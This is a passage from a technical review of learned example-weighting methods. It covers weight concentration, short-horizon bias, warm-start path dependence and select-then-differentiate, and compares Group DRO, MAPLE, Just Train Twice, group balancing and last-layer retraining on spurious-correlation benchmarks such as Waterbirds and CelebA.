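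### Weight concentration

Ivanova and Ablin trace weight concentration to the relative speeds of the weights and the model. In their analysis, every training example has a stored weight and the weights sum to 1. Each example also has a score, which is its hypergradient with the sign reversed, computed at the current parameters instead of the fully trained ones:

$$s_i=\nabla C(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

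Each update multiplies every weight by an exponential of its score and rescales the total to 1. For very small steps, the joint run follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\alpha\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=\beta\,w_i\Big(s_i-\sum_k w_k s_k\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of the model and $\beta$ the speed of the weights. An example gains weight if its score is above the weighted average.

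If $\beta$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, the model has time to adapt to each change in the weights. Ivanova and Ablin prove that the weights then follow the same path as in exact gradient descent on the bilevel problem. If $\beta$ is much larger, the weights settle before the model's parameters change noticeably.

In the simplest frozen case, all the training losses have the same curvature, so the scores stay constant. Each weight is then proportional to its starting value times $e^{\beta t s_i}$. For three examples with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, this gives:

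| $\beta t$ | Score 1 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The second example is nearly as useful as the first, but it ends up with almost no weight. In the exact problem, the model would fit the first example more closely as its weight grew, so its gradient would shrink and its score would fall. With frozen parameters, this correction comes too late.

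The scores generally change with the weights, because $H$ depends on the weights. But the weights can settle only when all the examples with non-zero weight have the same score. Each score is the dot product of that example's gradient with a single vector, $H^{-1}\nabla C$, which has $p$ entries if the model has $p$ parameters. Each example with non-zero weight adds one equation that this vector must satisfy, so there is generally no solution with more than $p$ such examples. Ivanova and Ablin did not prove that the weights always settle, and the weights oscillated in some of their simulations. In simulations with five examples and three parameters, most random starting points led to a single non-zero weight.

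This bound gives little information about overparameterised models, where $p$ exceeds the number of training examples. The theory also assumes strong convexity, as does Ivanova and Ablin's result on density ratios. The constant-score argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, though, so a large model is not necessarily safe.

To test the theory, Ivanova and Ablin trained a linear classifier with a small L2 penalty on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them mislabelled. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, every image is equally likely to have any of the ten labels. The training labels alone then contain no information about the digits, so any accuracy above chance depends on the clean set.

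They varied the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's and ran each setting for 12,000 steps. At the lowest ratios, the weights had hardly moved and accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the weights distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on only the 800 correctly labelled images. At higher ratios, the weights collapsed and accuracy fell. In the most extreme runs, one image had all the weight. Even then the model was much more accurate than one trained on that image alone, because it had learned from many others before the collapse.

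The race between nearly constant scores is a likely explanation for this collapse. The bound of $p$ non-zero weights can't explain it, because a linear classifier for ten digits has 7,840 parameters, not counting biases, so the bound would allow nearly all 8,000 images to keep some weight.

Convergence theorems for warm-started methods do not rule out concentration either. According to Ivanova and Ablin, these theorems require the weights to move more slowly than a threshold that is intractable to compute. The theorems also guarantee only that the hypergradient goes to zero, which can also happen when the weights are concentrated.

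The remedy is a lower learning rate for the weights, but this slows training. Ivanova and Ablin estimate that training at a ratio of 0.1 is about 1,000 times slower than at 100. Slow weights are also a problem for label filtering, because the clean-set signal fades as the model fits the clean set. In an overparameterised network, weights that move slowly enough to avoid concentration may still be close to their starting values when the signal fades. The digit experiment could not reveal this problem, because a penalised linear classifier has only one best solution for each set of weights and will eventually unlearn a wrong label that has lost its weight.

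Another experiment suggests a different remedy, freezing the weights before they concentrate on a few points. The training set had 500 points from two groups that followed different linear rules, and only one group was relevant to the clean set. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights favoured the right group and were still well spread, so a model retrained with them would have done well. The jointly trained model learned too slowly to benefit, and the weights had concentrated by the time it converged. A practitioner would need some way to know when to freeze the weights. One candidate is the effective sample size, which falls as the weights concentrate.

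Concentration of weight on a few examples is mainly a risk for methods that store a weight for each example and keep the total fixed, so that one weight can rise only if others fall. The risk is lower for Learning to Reweight, whose weights last for only one batch, and for Meta-Weight-Net, which uses the same function to map every example's loss to a weight.

### Short-horizon bias

A one-step lookahead favours whatever lowers the clean-set loss immediately. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues studied how this affects the automatic tuning of learning rates.

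They used a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, and a version with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Let the loss be $\frac12(\theta_1^2+0.01\,\theta_2^2)$, which is steep in $\theta_1$ and nearly flat in $\theta_2$. Let the gradient noise have a standard deviation of 1 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. If training starts at $\theta_1^2=0.1$ and $\theta_2^2=1{,}000$, the loss is 5.05, nearly all of it from the flat direction. Two learning rates then give these expected losses:

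| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.04 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 0.59 |

The higher rate immediately adds noise in the steep direction, and over a single step this noise outweighs the progress in the flat direction. Over 200 steps the progress accumulates, while the noise stays at the same level. Looking only one step ahead therefore favors the lower rate, which is much worse in the long run.

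Wu and colleagues ran the full version with 1,000 parameters for 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. A schedule that chose the best learning rate and momentum for each next step ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings. The one-step choice was poor only when the gradients were noisy and the curvature also differed between directions, both of which are normal in neural networks.

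The same bias appeared in real networks. On handwritten digits, one learning-rate schedule was tuned for the loss after 100 steps and another for the loss after 20,000. When both ran for 20,000 steps, the first ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times higher. Tuning during training, with a lookahead of five steps, also drove the learning rate far too low. Reusing one batch throughout the lookahead removed the noise but drove learning rates so high that training became unstable.

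These results matter for example weights because doubling every weight has the same effect on gradient descent as doubling the learning rate. A one-step method that lets the total weight vary could therefore lower all the weights together just to reduce the noise. Ren and colleagues' normalisation prevents this but does not guarantee that the relative weights are right.

Das and colleagues show that the relative weights can be wrong even without noise. Their example has one parameter, $\theta$, and two data sources. The first source has weight $w$ and loss $\theta^2/2$, and the second has weight $1-w$ and loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$. The clean-set loss is also $\theta^2/2$, so the best choice is $w=1$.

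Suppose training starts at $\theta=-100$ with equal weights. A gradient step on either source or on the clean set would increase $\theta$, but the second source has a slightly larger gradient because its minimum is further away. The dot product with the clean-set gradient is 100 × 101 = 10,100 for the second source and 100 × 100 = 10,000 for the first, so the one-step rule shifts weight to the wrong source.

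With a learning rate of 0.1 for the model and 1 for the weights, the parameter passes zero after about 44 steps, when the right source's weight has fallen to around $10^{-37}$. The signal then reverses, but the weight doesn't return to one half until about step 900. Das and colleagues prove that, for a run of fixed length, the final weight of the right source goes to zero as the starting point moves further away. The one-step rule would recover in this example if training continued, so the theorem describes a failure of runs that are too short for their starting point.

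A longer lookahead avoids the mistake. After 51 steps with equal weights, the parameter would be to the right of zero, where more weight on the first source lowers the clean-set loss. A lookahead of that length therefore moves the weights in the right direction from the first update. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

For a more general result, Das and colleagues fix the total number of model steps at $N$ and update the weights once every $T$ steps. They assume that each source's loss is strongly convex and that the clean-set loss of the trained model is a convex function of the weights. The average weights over the run then have an excess clean-set loss, relative to the best weights, of at most

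$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}+\Big(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\Big)^{T-1}(c_2\eta T+c_3)+c_4\delta .$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's learning rate, $\mu$ measures how strongly the losses curve upwards, $\delta$ is the error in the approximate Hessian, and the $c$'s are constants. The first term grows with $T$ because a longer lookahead leaves fewer weight updates. The second is the short-horizon bias, which eventually shrinks almost exponentially as $T$ grows.

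The best $T$ for this bound grows like $\log N$. With noisy gradients, the bias shrinks much more slowly, and the best $T$ grows like $\sqrt{N\log N}$. If $N$ rises from 10,000 to one million, $\log N$ grows by half, whereas $\sqrt{N\log N}$ grows about twelvefold. The theorem doesn't give a value of $T$ for a particular network, because the constants are unknown and neural networks do not have strongly convex losses.

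Das and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on three versions of the handwritten digits: ordinary images, randomly rotated images, and images with wrong labels. The validation images were rotated, so the rotated training images were the most relevant. In runs of 1,000 and 5,000 steps, very short lookaheads gave the rotated images too little weight, which led to a high validation loss. Moderate lookaheads did best, and very long ones did worse because they allowed too few weight updates.

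The memory needed for a longer lookahead depends on the number of weights. The algorithm in this paper tracks how each weight has affected the model by storing a vector as large as the model for every weight. This is feasible for three data sources, but 50,000 example weights and a network with half a million parameters would require storing 25 billion numbers. Differentiating backwards avoids these vectors, but it uses more memory as the lookahead grows. The remedy therefore suits weighting a few large data sources better than weighting individual examples.

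Wu and colleagues suggest reducing the bias at its origin instead, either by rescaling the parameters so that curvature is similar in all directions or by using larger batches to reduce noise. They leave open whether existing optimisers could do this well enough. Neither change would help in the example with two data sources, which has a single parameter and no noise.

### Dependence on the path of training

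In an overparameterised model, many parameter settings fit the weighted training data equally well, so the bilevel problem doesn't specify which of the resulting models to evaluate on the clean set. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) show in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that the choice depends on the algorithm, particularly on whether it uses a warm start or a cold start. A cold start retrains the model from the same starting point after each change of weights. Warm and cold starts give the same result if the training loss is strongly convex and training always runs to convergence, because there is then only one solution.

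The two-point example, with labels of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, shows how they can differ. Suppose the weights switch back and forth between the two examples, and gradient descent runs to convergence after each switch. It always ends at the nearest parameters that fit the example with non-zero weight:

| Training | Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $\theta$ | Prediction for $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
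| Warm start, round 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | −1 |
| Warm start, round 2 | 1 and 0 | (0.75, −0.5, 0.25) | −0.25 |
| Warm start, round 3 | 0 and 1 | (0.75, −0.88, −0.13) | −1 |
| Warm start, round 4 | 1 and 0 | (0.94, −0.88, 0.06) | −0.81 |
| Cold start with the final weights | 1 and 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

After round 4, $x_2$ has a weight of zero but the model has nearly fitted it. With more rounds, the model would approach the ERM solution, (1, −1, 0). Someone who looked only at the final weights would conclude that $x_2$ had no influence.

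Vicol and colleagues measured this memory in two tasks. Dataset distillation learns a very small artificial training set such that a model trained on it does well on the original data. In the other task, they learned a transformation of the images (data augmentation) for a training set of only 50 images. They trained models with a cold start and with a warm start, and then retrained a new model using only the final settings from the warm start:

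| Training | Digits, one artificial image | Digits, ten artificial images | Digits, learned augmentation | CIFAR-10, learned augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 45.4% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Retrained with the final warm-start settings | 12.9% | 17.1% | 9.2% | 11.1% |

Under the warm start, the single image and its label kept changing during training, so the model learned all ten digits. The final image was nearly useless for training a new model, because one image can't represent ten digits.

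Vicol and colleagues measured accuracy on the same data they used to tune the settings, so some of the warm start's advantage may be overfitting. They warn that information about the validation data can leak into the model through the changing settings, even when there are few of them. They list example weighting among the tasks with many solutions for both the model and the weights, but did not run experiments on it. They also cite an exception from Luketina and colleagues, who tuned L2 penalties and the amount of added noise during training. In that work, retraining from scratch worked better than keeping the jointly trained model.

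For jointly learned weights, this means that a good final model is not evidence that the final weights are good. Retraining with the final weights would test them, but it requires one more training run. Franceschi and colleagues retrained successfully, but they trained only a linear classifier on selected images.

A cold start removes the dependence on earlier weights, but it takes a lot of computation. Vicol and colleagues needed 1,000 to 10,000 model steps for every update of the settings, which restricted them to linear models and small networks. A cold start can also make the weights impossible to learn. In the two-point example, all positive weights lead to the same model, so the hypergradient is zero.

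### Selecting a model before computing the hypergradient

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) remove the ambiguity by choosing the model with the lowest clean-set loss among all those that fit the weighted training data. They prove that if this model is unique, the hypergradient exists even though the training problem has many solutions. The formula is the usual one with the Hessian's pseudoinverse in place of its inverse, which ignores the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. If two models tie for the lowest clean-set loss, a small change in the weights can switch the choice from one to the other, and the hypergradient may not exist.

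Their algorithm trains several candidate models under the current weights, keeps the one with the lowest clean-set loss, and computes the hypergradient there. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, with one weight for each of two data sources. In the first test, one source was a clean set of instructions and answers, and the other was a corrupted version of the same kind of data. In the second, the sources were Chinese and English, and the test data were 60% Chinese. The comparison included ScaleBiO, an earlier bilevel method for weighting data sources, and a version of the new method with only one candidate:

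| Method | Weight on clean source | Test loss, clean and corrupted | Weight on Chinese | Test loss, Chinese and English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.610 | 0.500 | 2.407 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.443 | 0.623 | 2.371 |
| One candidate | 0.930 | 2.454 | 0.540 | 2.307 |
| Best of several candidates | 0.962 | 2.437 | 0.514 | 2.298 |

Selection gave the lowest test loss in both tests, but it improved on the single-candidate version by only 0.017 and 0.009, and the table has no error bars. In the bilingual test, the test loss was 0.109 lower than with equal weights throughout, but this gain is hard to credit to the learned weights because they ended up almost equal. Most of it must have come from something other than the final weights, such as the weights earlier in the run, the choice of candidates, or other differences in training.

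Masiha and colleagues also used the method to choose the mix of data for fine-tuning larger language models, giving each method the same time budget. On a grade-school math test, it beat the single-candidate version by 13.6 points with Qwen-2-7B, but by only 1.1 with Llama-3-8B and 0.7 with Gemma-2-9B. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two smaller gains are within the uncertainty due to the test set's size.

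The main drawback is that every weight update requires training and evaluating several models. To limit the computation in the language-model experiments, each candidate received only one training step per weight update. Candidates that start from similar parameters can't differ much after one step, so this is a very limited search among the possible solutions. The formal guarantee applies to a different version, which samples candidates by adding noise to long training runs. If the set of solutions has dimension $k$, the number of operations needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-(42+8k)}$. Even for $k=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{50}$, apart from constants and logarithms. Masiha and colleagues describe the guarantee as a worst-case result, not a model of practical running time.

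The theory also requires the set of solutions to be bounded. This excludes the two-point example, where the solutions form an infinite line, and unpenalised classifiers trained with cross-entropy, whose parameters grow without limit.

Choosing the model with the lowest clean-set loss may not be desirable. Vicol and colleagues question whether this criterion is useful for tuning, because it assumes that training will happen to find the solution that does best on the validation data. The criterion also uses the clean set twice, to update the weights and to choose among the candidates. If the clean set is small, the chosen model may fit those few examples best only by chance.

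## Do learned weights beat simpler methods when the test distribution shifts?

Most of the experiments so far had wrong training labels, so a method could do well just by ignoring some examples. If only the group proportions change, the weights have to affect what the model learns from examples it could fit anyway.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this problem, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird:

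| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that looked only at the background would get 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, which is zero for this model. If the four groups are equally common in the target distribution, the importance weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land.

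Two other benchmarks have the same structure. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are much more common in contradictions.

### Group DRO

Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation") minimises the highest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average. It needs to know the group of every training example. Each group $k$ has a weight $g_k$, which, in the form that Zhai and colleagues give, changes at every step according to

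$$g_k^{(t)}\;\propto\;g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu R_k(\theta^{(t-1)})\big).$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's average training loss and $\nu$ is a step size. Each example's weight is its group's weight divided by the group's size.

Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, $\nu$ is 0.1, and the loss on waterbirds on land stays 1 higher than the loss on the other groups. Each step multiplies that group's weight relative to the others by 1.105, so after 20 steps it has 71% of the total weight. But once the model fits all its training data, every $R_k$ is close to zero and the weights settle at positive values.

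Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM and with Group DRO, and measured worst-group accuracy on test data:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To convergence, usual regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
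| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After long training, Group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and less than a point better on MultiNLI. But on Waterbirds it stayed 17 points ahead, even though both networks fitted every training image. Byrd and Lipton had also seen weights keep their effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

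The strong L2 penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It lowered Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy from 100% to 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA, while early stopping lowered it to 74.2% and 85.1%, respectively. These drops agree with Zhai and colleagues' result that a penalty has to raise the training error before the weights can matter much.

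Regularisation made ERM worse, because a model that can't fit everything under equal weights gives up the rare groups first. For a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and the stopping epoch separately for each method, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also included fixed importance weights, which they implemented by sampling all groups equally often:

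| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Fixed importance weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights brought most of the gain. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune, the constant $C$ in a term $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ added to the loss of a group with $n_k$ examples. This term makes the model fit small groups more closely. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, it alone raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, so it may account for Group DRO's lead over fixed weights there.

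### MAPLE

Group DRO applies its worst-case criterion to the training data, where a large network can satisfy it by memorising the rare examples. In *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead apply the criterion to a validation set to choose example weights, and train the model in the ordinary way on the weighted data. Their method, MAPLE, needs no group labels for the training examples.

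On Waterbirds and CelebA, the criterion is the average loss over the 20% of validation examples with the highest loss. A model that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on mismatched images, so these tend to make up that 20%.

Each training example has a weight $w_i$, initially 1, and a probability $s_i$ of being kept. The probabilities add up to at most $K$, the number of examples to keep on average. MAPLE repeats these steps:

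1. Keep or drop each training example at random, with probability $s_i$ of keeping it.
2. Train a new model from scratch on the kept examples, using the weights $w_i$.
3. Compute the criterion on the validation set and estimate its gradient with respect to the weights and probabilities.
4. Take a gradient step on both, set negative weights to zero, and bring the probabilities back within their limits.

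The result is a weighted dataset for a final round of ordinary training. Because step 2 is a cold start, the weights don't depend on what an earlier model learned.

To save computation, step 3 differentiates only through the last step of training. An example's weight therefore rises in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient, as in learning to reweight, except that both gradients come from the end of a run. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would lower the weights of helpful examples.)

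### The theory behind MAPLE

Zhou and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for linear regression with unlimited data. They divide the input into core features $c$, which the model should use, and spurious features $s$, which it should ignore. If every combination of features and label has positive probability, they choose

$$w=\frac{P(y,c)\,P(s)}{P(y,c,s)}.$$

In the weighted data, the spurious features are independent of the label and the core features, so least squares gives the spurious features a coefficient of zero. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the features have mean zero.

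If the bird is the core feature of Waterbirds and the background the spurious one, the formula gives these weights:

| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 0.78 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird | 14.7 | 0.27 |

After weighting, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds have a land background, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird. But all four weights are positive, so they would have no lasting effect in an interpolating linear model. This problem does not arise in the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a unique solution for each set of weights.

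For neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two training examples in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but training on any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

MAPLE's claim to withstand overfitting rests on a second theorem. Let $R(w)$ be the true value of the criterion for the model trained with weights $w$. If the search can choose among $|\mathcal W|$ sets of weights and has $n$ validation examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its choice $\hat w$ satisfies

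$$R(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_{w}R(w)+\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal W|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search falls short of the best validation result, and replacing one validation example changes the criterion by at most $M/n$. The number of model parameters doesn't appear, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the complexity depends on the space of weights, not the size of the model.

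The conclusion holds for the last term, which measures overfitting to the validation set. Model size can still affect the bound through $\min_w R(w)$, the best result that any weights can produce. If the model interpolates and all positive weights lead to the same solution, the minimum over positive weights is the result of ERM. The bound then guarantees only that MAPLE will be about as good as ERM.

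The last term isn't small either. Waterbirds has about 1,200 validation images, and MAPLE learns 4,795 weights, which is fewer than a network has parameters but four times the number of validation images. Even if each weight could only be on or off, the term would be about $2.4M$. For an average over the worst fifth, $M$ is five times the range of the loss, so the bound is about twelve times the largest possible loss.

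### How MAPLE avoids interpolation

The theorem about positive weights doesn't cover weights of zero, which MAPLE can assign by dropping examples. On Waterbirds, dropping examples cut the training time from 8.4 to 6.7 GPU hours, which suggests that MAPLE removed about a fifth of the images. Balancing the groups by deletion alone would leave only 224 images.

The more important reason MAPLE avoids this overfitting is that the models never finish training. The published algorithm trains each model to convergence, but according to the appendix, each run in the search lasted three epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. Weight decay was 0.1 on Waterbirds and 0.01 on CelebA, far above the usual 0.0001. Fixed weights and Group DRO also work with short training and strong weight decay. MAPLE probably depends on these conditions, because an interpolating model's training gradients are close to zero,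 and so are the dot products that update the example weights.

Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the network on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. MAPLE performed close to a model trained without colour at every size, while the rival method fell further behind as networks grew. This is evidence that MAPLE is less sensitive to model size. But these runs stopped after 100 steps, and a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network trained until it fit every training label would have memorised many errors.

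MAPLE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, weights learned with an 18-layer network worked equally well for training a 50-layer one (91.2% and 91.6%), so they are useful beyond the run that produced them.

The learned weights on CelebA came fairly close to simple balancing, which would give each of the four groups 25% of the total weight. Blond men's share rose from under 1% to about 20%. Dark-haired men also ended at about 20%, and the two groups of women at about 30% each. Zhou and colleagues see this difference from equal shares as one reason MAPLE beats fixed group weights, but they didn't test this separately.

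MAPLE's most impressive result is on CIFARMNIST, where each image combines a CIFAR-10 photograph with a digit. The digit matches the label almost always in one part of the training data, 70% of the time in another, and only 10% of the time in the test data. Using a criterion that penalises reliance on such unstable features, MAPLE scored 82.9%. ERM scored 39.5%, the best competing method 63.9%, and a model trained without the digits 83.7%. The comparison didn't include balanced subsampling or a retrained last layer.

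### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is a much simpler method that also needs no group labels in the training set. It trains a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the training set with each of these examples repeated several times. The weights take only two values and don't change during the second run.

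On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the worst group. That group made up 19% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each selected image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the group proportions, which leaves little for a separate weight per image to improve.

Liu and colleagues also tried updating the selection while the second model trained, and tuned the settings again for each interval:

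| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

Frequent updates lowered performance by more than ten points. A related method, which always concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss, kept switching between the worst group and the others. These results are evidence against updating weights from the current training loss, but not against MAPLE, which evaluates the weights on separate data and restarts the model each time.

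Just Train Twice still relies on group labels for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%, but it dropped to 62.5% when Liu and colleagues tuned for average validation accuracy. Tuning with a tenth of the validation set, 119 images, still gave 86.9%, but halving that number of images lowered accuracy to 76.0%.

### Balancing the groups, with equal tuning

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful comparison of these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random settings of every method and ran each setting five times. They then chose each method's settings and stopping epoch by its worst-group accuracy on the same validation set, which had group labels. The comparison included two ways of balancing the data, group reweighting, which samples every group equally often, and group subsampling, which deletes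 examples until every group is as small as the smallest. It also used a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not.

The last column shows the average when Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, calculated from the drops they report:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
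| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 64.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With full tuning, Group DRO had no clear advantage over balancing except on MultiNLI, where it led by more than eight points. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training examples contain the negation words, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that complete balancing overcorrects for such a mild correlation. Weights that change in response to the losses can correct it more gently, so MultiNLI provides the best case for them among the four datasets.

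The last column supports the theory from the earlier sections. Without strong regularisation, group reweighting's lead over ERM shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, and Group DRO's from 7.0 to 6.1. Subsampling loses almost nothing and ends 13 points ahead of ERM, although it trains on only 224 of the Waterbirds images. Unlike giving examples positive weights, deleting some of them changes which ones the model has to fit.

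Most surprisingly, ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Much of a new method's apparent benefit can therefore come from tuning the baseline less thoroughly.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, question whether the whole network needs correcting. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much influence in its final decision.

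Their method keeps the ERM network but replaces its last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a random subset of the validation data in which all groups are the same size. It repeats this for ten random subsets and averages the results. The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty that pushes the classifier's weights on most features to zero. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments.

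*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also retrains the classifier on examples not used to train the rest of the network, and reports results that compare well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice. Separate data matters because a network's features make its training examples easier to classify than new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that reusing the training data gave much worse results.

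### Are the comparisons fair?

The best-known figures come from separate papers, and the methods use the validation set in different ways:

| Method | Group labels for training images | What it fits to the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just Train Twice | No | A few settings and the stopping epoch | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | A few settings and the stopping epoch | 89.1% | 85.6% |
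| Group DRO | Yes | A few settings and the stopping epoch | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| MAPLE | No | One weight per training image | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | The last layer and one penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% |

MAPLE beats Just Train Twice by five points on Waterbirds partly because it makes more use of the validation set. Zhou and colleagues' table also has the same worst-group figures for ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO as Liu and colleagues had published, so the methods didn't share a tuning budget or a stopping rule.

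Last-layer retraining is a closer match for MAPLE, because both learn thousands of numbers from held-out data and neither needs group labels for the training images. Last-layer retraining scores slightly higher on both datasets, and it requires one training run and a logistic regression instead of 50 or 100 short runs. However, it needs the validation group labels to balance its subsets, while MAPLE's criterion works without them. Kirichenko and colleagues also took the figures for competing methods from earlier papers. They justify training on the validation set by arguing that anyone with group labels should use them to improve the model and not just to tune it.

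Differences of a point or two mean little here, because ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies by much more than that between papers. It is 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues', 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues'. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%.

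### The standing in 2026

On present evidence, learned weights match simpler methods on these benchmarks but don't reliably beat them. In *Change is Hard*, still the broadest comparison, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms helped with some kinds of shift but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy worsened other important measures. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels.

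Newer papers haven't settled the matter, because many still combine figures from different sources. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its baseline results from the original papers wherever it can. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives the baselines the same tuning budget as its own method, but only on two datasets for which published figures were missing. Both papers' baselines include Group DRO and Just Train Twice but not MAPLE.

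*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a harder shift by changing the make-up of the minority group itself, for instance its mix of bird species. Most existing methods then lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy, and one that had led on the original CelebA drops by about 35%. Correct group proportions, whether from learned weights or from balancing, are not enough under this kind of shift.

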